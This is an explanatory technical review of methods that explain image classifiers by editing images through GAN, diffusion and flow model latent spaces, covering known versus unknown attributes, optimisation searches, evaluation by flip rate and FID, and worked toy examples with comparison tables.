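# Explaining image classifiers by editing known and unknown attributes in GAN latent spaces

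## What it means to explain a classifier by editing images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog, or young face or old face. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters learned in training, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from those parameters. One way to investigate a decision is to change a single property of the picture, run the classifier again, and see whether its answer changes.

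Suppose a classifier sorts portraits into "young" and "old", and labels one portrait "old". An image generator redraws the face without its glasses, keeping the hair, skin and expression the same. The classifier now labels it "young", so the glasses must have contributed to the first label. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Oran Lang and colleagues at Google used a system they named StylEx to search for such attributes in a classifier of perceived age. The paper's supplement lists adding or removing glasses third, behind skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system around the published weights and found the same attribute, but some of their numbers differed. For one of the glasses pictures, the original paper gives a probability of 17 percent, while they measured 39 percent with both the original classifier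 and their own version.

The target classifier is the classifier under study. Its last layer produces a logit for each class, which can be any positive or negative number, and a fixed formula turns logits into probabilities. For a classifier with two classes and a single logit ℓ, the formula is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), so a logit of 0 means 50 percent and a logit of 4 means about 98 percent. With more classes, the probability of each class is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of those exponentials over all classes. Lang and colleagues ran their search on logits. The difference between the scales matters because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. An edit that lowers the logit from 6 to 4 moves the probability only from 99.8 to 98.2 percent, while an equal drop from 1 to −1 moves it from 73 to 27 percent and flips the label.

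### How a GAN draws an image

Redrawing a face without its glasses takes a program that can produce realistic faces. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is one such program. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator G takes in a list of random numbers z and puts out an image G(z). The discriminator D takes in an image and puts out the probability that it came from the training photographs and not from G. Training alternates between the two. Some steps adjust D so that real photographs score high and generated images low; the others adjust G so that its images score higher. In symbols, the adjustments to D raise, and those to G lower, the quantity

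E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, there is a single optimum, where the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than output ½ for every image. Actual training is not guaranteed to reach it. If G is updated too often relative to D, it may map many different inputs to the same image and lose part of the variety in its training data. This makes it less useful for explanation, since a generator that never produces glasses, for example, cannot be used to show how glasses affect a classifier. *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes in its history of the field that the discriminator is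 used only for training.

The generator produces an image from a list of numbers called the latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, and any structure in the space comes from training. To edit an image, one changes its code slightly and runs the generator again.

This is useful only because nearby codes give similar images. They do so partly because G is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump when its input changes slightly. But a continuous function can still be very steep, so the similarity also has to be shown by experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between the codes of handwritten digits and got rows of images in which one digit gradually turns into another. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) treats such walks as a test,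 since sharp transitions would suggest that the generator had memorised its training images.

A walk through latent space does not always change the image smoothly. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, which introduced StyleGAN, note that a feature missing from both ends of a path can appear in the middle. They devised perceptual path length to measure how much the image visibly changes over tiny steps in the latent code. For StyleGAN2, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, added a training penalty that encourages a step of a given size in latent space to change the image by a fixed amount, wherever the step starts and whichever direction it takes. On faces, the penalty cut the path length from 158.0 to 122.5. Later changes to the architecture raised it again,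 and the finished StyleGAN2 scored 145.0, against 212.1 for the original StyleGAN.

StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 matter for a second reason, which is that they offer four places to edit the code. The input noise z first passes through a small eight-layer network, which turns it into another code, w, of the same length. At each layer of the generator a further learned formula turns w into a set of style values. Each style value scales one feature map, a grid of numbers from which the layer builds up the picture. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, give the sizes for a StyleGAN2 that draws images 1,024 pixels on a side:

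| Space | What the code holds | Numbers in it |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The random input noise | 512 |
| W | The transformed code, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | A separate W code for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S (StyleSpace) | The individual style values of all layers | 9,088 |

A change in Z or W affects every layer at once. W+ allows one code for the coarse layers and another for the fine ones. Karras, Laine and Aila showed that copying only the coarse styles from one face to another carries over pose, face shape and eyeglasses, but not the colours. S allows changes to a single number, called a style channel, and separates attributes more cleanly than the other three spaces. Of the 9,088 channels, 6,048 act on the feature maps. The other 3,040 act where the generator converts feature maps into colours, and Wu and colleagues found that these change colour but not shape.

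Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, now produce better images than GANs. But *LatentGandr* (2026), a paper on exploring latent spaces visually, still rates the latent directions of GANs as a better match for things people have names for, such as age or expression. StyleGAN2 therefore remains in use in this area of research. The experiments in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) use new StyleGAN2 generators for animals and plant leaves, each of which took about 140 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor.

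### Counterfactual images

The face without its glasses is a counterfactual image, a picture edited to show what would change the target classifier's output. The name comes from statements of the form "had the picture been like this, the answer would have been that". *Explaining in Style* gives the example of enlarging a cat's pupils, which lowers the probability of "cat" by 10 percent.

A good counterfactual image changes the classifier's output, looks real, and differs little from the original in other ways. The last requirement matters because a random photograph of a dog would usually meet the first two for a cat-or-dog classifier. But it would differ from the original photograph of a cat in so many ways that we couldn't tell which difference changed the output.

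Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual formulation as an optimisation problem. Given an image x, find the image x̃ that

minimises d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here d is a distance between images, f is the classifier's score, positive for the original class and negative for the other, and M is the "data manifold", roughly the set of images that could pass for real. They argue that this objective is the wrong one. If a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips its classification may be a set of faint, unrelated adjustments that no viewer could interpret. Visibly changing only the mouth is a bigger edit but a better explanation. They would also prefer an ugly image that exposes the feature the classifier uses to an attractive one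 that hides it. Both points seem right, and together they suggest reading "changes little else" as a limit on the number of properties that change, more than on the number of pixels, since removing a pair of glasses changes one property but many pixels.

The requirements also conflict with one another. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) compares several methods and reports that those whose images most reliably reached the target class also tended to be those that changed the original most.

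Researchers usually score the first requirement by the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes after the edit. They commonly score realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues' *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). A standard network, Inception, computes features from the generated images and the real ones, and FID measures the distance between the two sets using the mean and covariance of their features, so lower is better. With means m and m′ and covariances C and C′, the squared distance is |m − m′|² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½), where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

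Karras and colleagues show in the StyleGAN2 paper that generators with identical FID can produce images of markedly different quality. They suspect that Inception's features respond more to texture than to shape. FID is also misleadingly low when a set of edited images is compared with the originals, because each edited image shares most of its pixels with its original. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) addresses this by splitting both sets in two and comparing edited images from one half with originals from the other.

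Heatmaps are the more familiar kind of visual explanation. A method such as Grad-CAM colours the regions of a picture that contributed most to the classifier's answer. On the portrait, it might highlight the area around the eyes. But that area contains glasses, eyebrows, wrinkles and perhaps make-up, and the heatmap doesn't show which of them mattered or how it would have to change to alter the answer. Heatmaps are even less useful for properties that have no particular location, such as size or overall colour.

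An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberately chosen changes that flip the classifier's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, observe that such an image answers the counterfactual question in a sense, since it identifies a change that would have altered the output. But people can't learn about the classifier's biases from a change they can't see. Liu and colleagues therefore searched through the inputs of a GAN rather than raw pixels, which in their view ensures a meaningful edit.

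Keeping an edited image realistic does not seem to ensure that the edit explains the classifier. Bender and colleagues argue that classifiers behave erratically in places even among realistic images, so an edit can stay on the manifold and still flip the answer by exploiting a local quirk. They tested this by training a copy of the classifier from a different random start and counting how many flips carried over. In one experiment, on a smile classifier whose training faces carried a misleading copyright tag, an editing method called DiME flipped 88.5 percent of the images, but only 12.4 percent of those flips held for the copy. DiME edits with a diffusion model, but the argument does not depend on the type of generator. A high flip rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) adds to the definition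 of a counterfactual the condition that realistic images in its immediate neighbourhood must also receive the new class.

### Known and unknown attributes

Changing one property of an image while keeping the rest fixed requires choosing which property to change. Liu and colleagues distinguished between known and unknown attributes. A known attribute is one that somebody names before the edit and specifies with labels, examples or words. Eyeglasses are a known attribute in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 annotated celebrity photographs. A generator trained with those annotations can add glasses to a face on request. When Liu and colleagues let an automatic search alter such attributes, the faces whose classification changed from "young" to "old" had acquired glasses.

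An unknown attribute is found by searching the latent space and named only afterwards, if at all. For a cat-or-dog classifier, the StylEx search found a style channel that opens and closes the animal's mouth, although nobody had labelled mouths or proposed them as a candidate attribute.

Whether an attribute is known or unknown depends on the procedure, not on the attribute itself. Glasses were a known attribute for Liu and colleagues and an unknown one for Lang and colleagues, whose search started without a list. Testing known attributes can determine whether glasses matter to a given classifier, but it cannot find an attribute that isn't on the list. A search can, but a person must then look at the edited images and work out what changed.

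### The classifier and the true label

Editing an image shows what the classifier responds to, which may differ from what causes the true label. An age classifier, for example, can come to depend on glasses merely because older people wear them more often in its training photographs, even though taking off glasses doesn't make anyone younger. Lang and Mosseri (2022) write in *Introducing StylEx* that their method "explains a classifier, not reality", and they count this as a benefit because it reveals such biases.

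In medicine the gap is harder to see, because viewers have fewer intuitions about what should matter in a scan. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a Google study that applied StylEx to medical images, cautions that the attributes StylEx finds can reflect how hospitals deliver care, or social and cultural factors, as well as physiology. The method cannot distinguish between these causes, so an attribute that changes a diagnostic classifier's output is at best a hypothesis about the disease.

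*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) treats dependence on a classifier as a defect and does without one. It takes two sets of medical images, such as images of healthy people and of patients, separates the factors common to both sets from those particular to each, and uses StyleGAN2 to swap only the particular ones. The edited images show how the two groups differ, so a doctor studying the disease may well prefer them to explanations of a classifier. They don't help someone auditing a classifier for bias, because images made without the classifier can't show its mistakes.

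## Searching for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer

One way to decide which property to edit is to leave the choice to an optimisation procedure, which looks for the smallest change that gives the classifier's answer a chosen new value. In 2019 Liu and colleagues formulated this search in a way that covers both known and unknown attributes. Let I be the original image, C the target classifier, and A′ a list of attribute values, such as 1 for glasses and 0 for a moustache. The generator G redraws I with those values. The search looks for the list A′ that

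minimises ‖I − G(I; A′)‖₁, subject to C(G(I; A′)) = c′

where c′ is the class we want the classifier to give. The first expression is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two images over all their pixels. If nobody has named any attributes, a latent code takes the place of A′ and the rest of the formula stays the same.

Deep networks make this problem too irregular to solve exactly, so Liu and colleagues replaced the strict condition with a penalty:

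minimise λ · loss(C(G(I; A′)), c′) + ‖I − G(I; A′)‖₁

The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to c′. It is 4.6 when p is 1 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. λ sets how much pixel change is acceptable for a given gain in p.

Gradient descent then minimizes the total. Each step generates the image, runs the classifier, and works backwards through both networks to calculate how a small change in each entry of A′ would affect the total. It then shifts every entry slightly in the direction that lowers the total. This requires access to the classifier's internals, so it won't work on a classifier that only returns labels. If λ is too low, the image barely changes and keeps its class, and if λ is too high, the class changes but the edit is larger than necessary. Liu and colleagues suggest finding the right value by bisection,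 which starts with one λ that fails to change the class and one that succeeds, tries the midpoint, replaces whichever endpoint gave the same result, and repeats.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) had already used the two-part objective on latent codes in *xGEMs*, with a fixed λ, and followed the path until the label switched. Liu and colleagues extended the search to named attributes and proposed adjusting λ.

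In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) worked out why searching the code has a different effect from searching the pixels. Let g be the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the pixels, and J the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each number in the code. A small step of size η in the code moves the image by about η J Jᵀ g. Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes the part of g that the generator cannot produce, which contains most of the meaningless noise. They checked this with an invertible generator on artificial data lying along a three-dimensional spiral. Over 1,000 searches, the median distance from the spiral was 2.34 when they searched the raw coordinates and 0.01 when they searched the code.

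### Digits and faces

Liu and colleagues used the search to produce criticisms, which are edited images that the classifier assigns to a different class, and prototypes, which are images edited to make the classifier more confident of the class it already gives. The smallest edit that keeps the original class is no edit at all, so for prototypes they changed the loss to reward extra confidence. Earlier work selected prototypes and criticisms from existing data, but a generator can make new ones for any image.

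The first experiments edited unknown attributes on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The classifier was right on 99.10 percent of the test images. The generator was a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, with a code of only ten numbers. Some searches started from a 9 and moved towards other digits. On the way to 2 and to 6, the intermediate images showed the 9 first turning into a 0. The searches for prototypes turned untidy digits into more regular handwriting.

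Liu and colleagues read these paths as a sign of which digits the classifier treats as similar. That seems too strong, because the objective neither rewards nor penalises passing through a third class. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based more on the generator. Training fills an ordinary latent space densely with images of all classes, so a path between two distant classes may have to cross a third. The detour through 0 may therefore reflect how this DCGAN arranged its digits, and another DCGAN could well have arranged them differently.

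For known attributes, Liu and colleagues edited CelebA portraits with AttGAN, a GAN that changes chosen attributes of a face and keeps the rest. *AttGAN* (2017) covers 13 attributes: age, gender, eyeglasses, baldness, a fringe, three hair colours, bushy eyebrows, an open mouth, a moustache, no beard, and pale skin. The target classifier sorted faces into young and old. Its reported accuracy of 90.89 percent is an average over attributes, not its accuracy on age.

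If the search may change all 13 attributes, it can change the classifier's answer to "old" just by increasing the age attribute, which makes AttGAN add wrinkles. Liu and colleagues therefore held age at its original value and let the search change the other 12. In these searches, faces acquired glasses as their label changed from "young" to "old". Liu and colleagues also counted glasses in the training photographs and found them much more often on people labelled "old".

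But the paper shows only three such faces, all women's, and doesn't report how often this happens across CelebA. Other attributes changed along with glasses, and the paper lists the five that changed most for each face. AttGAN also learned from CelebA, so it may make a face look slightly older whenever it adds glasses. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

They also ran the search on two men whose true label was "old", editing each face both toward a prototype of "old" and toward "young". The first man's face hardly changed on the way to the prototype, while the second man's changed a great deal. The reverse happened on the way to "young". They concluded that the first man looks typical of the class and the second is an outlier already close to "young". The size of the edit is therefore also useful as a rough measure of how secure a classification is.

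Joshi and colleagues had run a stricter test the year before, planting a bias and measuring how often the search exposed it. They trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond. One saw every CelebA face with either colour, and the other saw only black-haired men and blonde women. After each edit that switched the hair label, a separate classifier checked whether the face's gender had changed too. Gender changed in 17 percent of cases for the first classifier and 43 percent for the second. The search picked up the planted bias, but a few examples of a changed attribute are weak evidence of bias, since gender also changed in 17 percent of cases without the planted bias.

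The search can also understate a bias. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not. They estimated that edits towards "smiling" should change the gender 75 percent of the time. Their own method, DiVE, changed it 22 percent of the time, and a version of Joshi and colleagues' search changed it 29 percent of the time.

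### Why the label's own attribute has to stay fixed

A case small enough to solve by hand shows what goes wrong if the search may change the obvious attribute. Suppose the logit for "old" is

ℓ = −2 + 1.5a + 0.5b

where a is how much older the generator makes the face look and b is how prominent the glasses are. Both are 0 in the original, so the classifier gives "old" a probability of 12 percent. Let the cost of an edit be |a| + |b|. The label flips at ℓ = 0. A unit of a raises the logit by 1.5 and a unit of b by only 0.5, so the cheapest flip uses a alone, with a = 2/1.5 = 4/3. We learn that the classifier calls older-looking faces old, and the glasses never appear, even though the classifier depends on them. If we hold a at 0, b has to supply the whole change and must reach 2/0.5 = 4, at three times the cost.

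That larger edit may be impossible. If the generator can only draw values of b from 0 to 1, adding glasses raises the logit from −2 to −1.5, and no edit to b flips the label. The classifier still depends on glasses, so the change in the logit is worth recording as well as whether the label flipped.

Rodríguez and colleagues call an edit trivial if it changes the attribute that the label names. They measured how common trivial edits are for a CelebA classifier of "young". They counted an edit as non-trivial if it changed this classifier's answer but not that of a second face classifier trained on far more data. They compared DiVE with Joshi and colleagues' search and with Progressive Exaggeration, a GAN that takes the desired classifier score as an input.

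| Method | Attributes changed per edit | Non-trivial edits |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.12% |
| Search of Joshi and colleagues, newer generator | 6.92 | 18.56% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.51% |
| DiVE, with latent numbers grouped | 4.58 | 51.07% |

When the attributes are unknown, nobody can say in advance which numbers in the latent code to hold fixed, so Rodríguez and colleagues use the classifier to estimate which ones. For each latent number zᵢ, they compute the Fisher information, the average of (∂ log p / ∂zᵢ)², which is large when a small change in zᵢ strongly affects the output. In the toy case, the Fisher information for a is 9 times that for b (1.5² / 0.5²), so a search that avoids the most influential number would hold a fixed and change b.

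This rule assumes that the label's own attribute influences the classifier most, which may not be true of a badly biased classifier. If an age classifier relied on glasses more than on wrinkles, the rule would freeze the glasses and hide the bias an auditor was looking for. The grouped version of DiVE reduces this risk by clustering latent numbers that affect the classifier together and producing a separate explanation from each cluster, so the glasses should still appear in one of the explanations.

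### Edits that change several attributes

In the toy case, the smallest edit changed a single attribute because the size of an edit was |a| + |b|. If size were a² + b², the smallest edit that flips the answer would be a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, because two moderate changes would then add up to less than one large one. Liu and colleagues measured size in pixels, which matches neither formula exactly. Their measure favours changes to attributes that cover a small area, but it does not discourage changing six attributes slightly instead of changing one a lot.

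The table shows the same problem in the search by Joshi and colleagues, which changed nearly seven attributes per edit. DiVE, the method by Rodríguez and colleagues, adds an L1 penalty on the change to the latent code and a term that pushes alternative explanations apart. It changed 4.81 attributes per edit, which is still far more than one. The older search changed 6.70 even with DiVE's generator, so most of the improvement came from the new objective.

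### Edits that stop short of the wanted score

The penalty can also bring the search to rest too early. In the toy case, with |a| + |b| as the distance, the relaxed objective reaches its minimum where the gain from a little more a exactly equals its cost. Once λ is large enough to move a at all, this happens at

p = 1 − 1/(1.5λ)

With λ = 1, the search stops at a = 0.87 and a probability of 33 percent, so the label doesn't change. Bisection would find λ = 4/3, which puts the image on the decision boundary, at 50 percent. Reaching 99 percent would require λ to be about 67 and a to be 4.4. The smallest edit that flips the label therefore always leaves the probability close to 50 percent.

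In practice, gradients can also fade before the image reaches the target class. Cao and colleagues compared methods on a version of MNIST built for measuring changes in handwriting. A search of this type, using a variational autoencoder (a generator trained together with an encoder) instead of a GAN, reached the target class 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent for their own method, LeapFactual. LeapFactual learns a flow that replaces the class information in a latent code with that of the target class, and it applies this flow in many small steps.

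They also argue that crossing the classifier's boundary isn't enough, since the boundary may be in the wrong place. They tested this on photographs of galaxies, using a deliberately weak classifier that was 81.1 percent accurate. Retraining it with added counterfactuals from just beyond the boundary lowered its accuracy to 79.7 percent, while using counterfactuals pushed further into the target class raised it to 82.4 percent. The images near the boundary were evidently poor examples of their intended class. Someone auditing the classifier may still want them, because pushing further can add changes that weren't needed to change the classifier's answer.

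A simpler remedy is to drop the distance penalty and keep editing the image until the classifier reaches a chosen score. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) did this with an autoencoder, turning 4s into 9s and vice versa. With a target score of 50 percent, its edits changed about 30 percent of the pixels, compared with 97 percent for a plain search over pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues set the target at 99 percent and tried several types of generator, including a DCGAN and StyleGAN. Their search returns nothing if it hasn't reached the target after a fixed number of steps, so that users don't mistake an unfinished edit for an explanation.

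Dombrowski and colleagues found that even without the penalty, their edited images stayed much closer to their own originals than to other images of the same class. They compared their method with that of Joshi and colleagues, lowering the target to 50 percent to make the comparison fair. The penalty kept images more similar to the originals, but the search took longer, and its edits less often changed the answer of a second, independently trained classifier.

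Aiming for a higher score does not address the other two problems. In the toy case, plain gradient steps without a penalty move the trivial attribute, a, three times as far as b, and reach 99 percent at about a = 3.96 and b = 1.32. Dombrowski and colleagues ran this kind of search on CelebA, and it raised a blond-hair classifier's score by making the hair blond. To learn whether anything else could raise the score, an auditor would have to hold hair colour constant, as Liu and colleagues did with age.

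## Choosing an image generator and encoding a real image in it

Searching for an edit requires a generator that can produce the right kind of image. Editing a real photograph also requires a latent code from which the generator can reconstruct that photograph. Errors in either can look like facts about the classifier. For example, if the reconstructed face is missing a wrinkle, the classifier's output may change before any edit.

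### What a GAN needs from its training images

GANs work best when trained on many images of one kind of thing, all framed alike. Faces suit them, partly because CelebA has an aligned version with the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place in every picture. Medical scans are often as uniform, and a few thousand can be enough. He and Gori trained StyleGAN2 generators on sets of 7,000 and 17,000 retinal scans, 8,000 brain scans and 2,500 images of blood cells, all at 256×256 pixels.

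Less uniform subjects are harder. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) points out that pictures of cars and horses lack the common structure of faces. Wu and colleagues found that 31 percent of a StyleGAN2's style channels act consistently on one region of the picture, such as the hair or a wheel, when the subject is faces, compared with 15 percent for cars and 8 percent for bedrooms. The bedroom generator also drew much smaller images, so framing may not explain the whole difference. With fewer local controls, an auditor has fewer ways to change one thing at a time.

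Even well-framed images can cause problems for a GAN if they come from many sources. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, argue that GANs trained on photographs of the retina mix up the patient's attributes with the camera type, image quality and lighting. They chose a diffusion model instead, because such models train more stably and cover more of the variety in the data. They still needed about 49,500 photographs to train it. Eye specialists and AI researchers could not tell the generated photographs from real ones, but they did better than chance with generated optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section.

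### How diffusion and flow models make a counterfactual

To make a counterfactual with a diffusion model, one adds noise to the photograph only part of the way, so that its rough layout survives, and then uses the model to remove the noise in small steps. At each step, the gradient of the classifier's loss pushes the image towards the target class, while penalties on the distance from the original pull it back. The noisy image at step t is z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where x is the photograph, ε is random noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The classifier was trained on clean images, so it may respond erratically to z. DiME, the 2022 diffusion method that Bender and colleagues tested, therefore removes all the noise at every step to produce a clean image for the classifier, which makes its compute grow with the square of the number of steps. Faster methods estimate the clean image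 in one calculation, (z − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a, where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise.

In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut worsens the results. For a smile classifier on CelebA, replacing DiME's full denoising with the one-step estimate raised FID from 3.17 to 95.76 and cut the flip rate from 97.2 to 55.2 percent. Making the guidance eight times stronger flipped every image, but FID was still 15.94. They then confined the edit to roughly the 5 percent of pixels with the largest classifier gradients, reselecting them at each step. FID fell to 0.71, every image still flipped, and the method ran over 30 times faster than DiME.

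That FID is low partly because the edited images copy pixels from the originals they are compared with. When Guo and colleagues compared them with photographs of other people instead, the FID was 3.29, and they list this bias among the limitations of their evaluation. The bias also complicates the comparison with GANs. On larger CelebA portraits, STEEX, a GAN-based method from 2022, had an FID of 21.9 for smiles, against 18.1 for DiME and 2.51 for MaskDiME. Most of the gain on faces therefore came after the switch to diffusion, and masking probably accounts for much of it. A GAN's edit could be pasted into the original photograph in the same way.

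Diffusion has a clearer advantage on more varied images. On street scenes, STEEX had an FID of 58.8, while DiME, which uses no mask, had 7.94. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, is harder still. Guo and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras, Persian cats into Egyptian cats, and cougars into cheetahs, and the reverse. MaskDiME flipped at least 99.7 percent of the images in each pair, and DiME flipped none. RCSB, an older masked method, produced more realistic ImageNet edits than MaskDiME as measured by FID, but it needs about ten times the memory. Guo and colleagues also warn that classifier gradients are noisy on ImageNet and can put the mask in the wrong place.

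Two later methods from the same university are even faster. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) holds the noise at one level and corrects the noisy image up to 15 times, using a separately trained network that predicts the clean image in one pass. The search stops once the target class reaches a probability of 85 percent. FiRe made 1,000 smile edits in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. The noise level determines how much the method can change. At 20 percent noise, it flipped the prediction for only 87.3 percent of the larger portraits. At 40 percent it flipped 99.9 percent with an FID of 1.98, and at 80 percent it flipped just as many but FID rose to 12.6. In chest X-rays, it removed pacemakers and flipped every prediction of a pacemaker classifier. Unlike MaskDiME, which reuses existing models, FiRe needs a new network for each dataset, and training one took 8.5 to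 20.4 hours on four graphics processors.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, in which a network gives the velocity v that carries a noisy code towards a clean one. The classifier's push u can work against this flow. When u·v is negative, the opposing part of u is (u·v / |v|²)v, and CLEAR weakens only that part. On the larger portraits, it was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME, with an FID of 2.18. FiRe's speed test used smaller images, so the two speed-ups do not show whether CLEAR or FiRe is faster.

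CLEAR works on codes from an autoencoder, and compressing a picture and expanding it again changes parts that should stay fixed, even without an edit. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the final step of copying the original pixels back around the edit, FID rose from 2.18 to 3.52. Modern diffusion methods that work on compressed codes therefore have the same reconstruction problem as GANs.

A flow model can also steer a GAN. LeapFactual, whose results on digits and galaxies appear in the previous section, works on the codes of many kinds of generator. Cao and colleagues applied it to the W codes of StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each step runs the flow backwards under the current label, which removes class information from the code, and then forwards under the target label. The classifier was CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It stood in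 for a human annotator, who could provide labels but not gradients, so they used only its labels. After five steps, 70.6 percent of the faces had the target label, and after twenty steps, 99.3 percent did. StyleGAN3 had generated the input faces, so this test avoided most of the difficulty of encoding a real photograph.

### What the classifier contributes to a guided edit

The gradient that guides a diffusion model sometimes comes from a second classifier as well as the one under study. Ilanchezian and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier guided the model poorly. Its gradients did not match visible signs of disease, and the edited retinal image could look much like the original. They trained a second classifier to resist adversarial examples, which made its gradients more meaningful but its predictions less accurate. At each step, they used the second classifier's gradient, adjusting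 its direction where necessary to keep it within a cone around the ordinary classifier's gradient.

The resulting picture partly reflects what the second classifier responds to. This does little harm when the picture is used to teach doctors or patients, as Ilanchezian and colleagues propose, but it makes the picture a weaker explanation of the first classifier, since a lesion may appear mainly because of the second. The method was also fairly slow, at 1.14 minutes per image.

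*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. It also gives a diffusion model something close to the latent directions of a GAN. Its generator, a diffusion autoencoder, stores most of an image's content in a short code, typically 512 numbers, and fine detail, such as single strands of hair, in a noise map as large as the image.

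They start from one photograph and make many small random changes to its short code. For each changed code they generate the image, record the classifier's score f, and record the perceptual distance s from the original. A small network then learns to predict both from the code. Its gradient is easy to compute, and gives the direction

d = ∇(f̂ + λŝ)

where the hats mark the small network's predictions and λ weighs similarity against the change in score. A step against d lowers the score. For any other photograph they reuse the same d and only try out different step lengths.

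A single direction found from one face flipped an age classifier's predictions on 96.0 percent of the larger CelebA portraits and a smile classifier's on 97.5 percent, although the generator was trained on a different face dataset. On chest X-rays, the share of predictions flipped by a single direction ranged from 74.7 percent for lung lesions to 91.4 percent for lung opacity.

A direction that flips the age classifier's decisions across a whole dataset can change several attributes at once, so finding one does not show that the classifier depends on a single attribute. The direction d changed the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men more often have moustaches. On average, the edits changed 4.51 attributes of a face, compared with 1.53 for ACE, a method that turns adversarial examples into visible edits with a diffusion model. When Sobieski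 and Biecek repeated the search from five different photographs, the flip rates were nearly the same, averaging 96.4 percent, but the directions altered the skin, eyes and chin differently, so different combinations of changes may work equally well.

The eigenvectors of the small network's matrix of second derivatives give further directions at right angles to one another, so an image can have more than one explanation. For smiles, the best three directions flipped the classifier's decision on 91.4, 78.1 and 72.7 percent of a test set, and each changed the mouth and cheeks differently. Directions at right angles in the latent space don't necessarily correspond to separate attributes, so a person still has to look at the pictures.

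### Swapping the class-specific part of a code

He and Gori's swap, which needs no classifier, works on StyleGAN2 codes. Given two sets of brain scans, one with tumours and one without, they train a network to split each code w into a common part c and a class-specific part s. Training enforces three conditions:

- The two parts must add up to the original code, c + s ≈ w, and the generator must be able to redraw the scan from their sum.
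- A discriminator must be unable to tell from c which set the scan belongs to.
- Another network must be unable to predict s from c.

For the brain scans, they assume that only the patients' codes have a class-specific part. If c₁ is the common part of a healthy person's code and s₂ is the specific part of a patient's, then G(c₁ + s₂) is an image of the healthy person's brain with a tumour like the patient's. Leaving s₂ out of the patient's code removes the tumour from the patient's image.

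With only the first condition, a separate classifier gave 53.5 percent of the swapped scans the intended label. Adding the discriminator raised this to 63.8 percent, and adding the last condition raised it to 93.9 percent. The separation between c and s was good but incomplete. A simple classifier could tell tumour scans from healthy ones 95 percent of the time using only s and 58 percent of the time using only c, where chance is 50 percent.

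In some pairs of classes, both classes need a specific part. He and Gori tested this on two eye conditions, retinal swelling and deposits called drusen, each of which has its own signs. The intended label resulted 62.7 percent of the time when only one class had a specific part, and 87.6 percent when both did.

They then compared their brain scan edits with edits made by diffusion methods, including ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a version of DiME that uses the one-step estimate. L1 here is the average change per pixel.

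| Method | FID, adding tumours | Flip rate, adding | L1 change, adding | FID, removing tumours | Flip rate, removing | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Gori | 27.5 | 0.953 | 0.021 | 37.5 | 0.914 | 0.25 |
| FastDiME | 32.4 | 0.905 | 0.017 | 51.4 | 0.696 | 16.1 |
| DiME | 38.4 | 0.947 | 0.026 | 48.8 | 0.741 | 294.1 |
| ACE | 38.6 | 0.977 | 0.003 | 39.4 | 0.895 | 21.4 |

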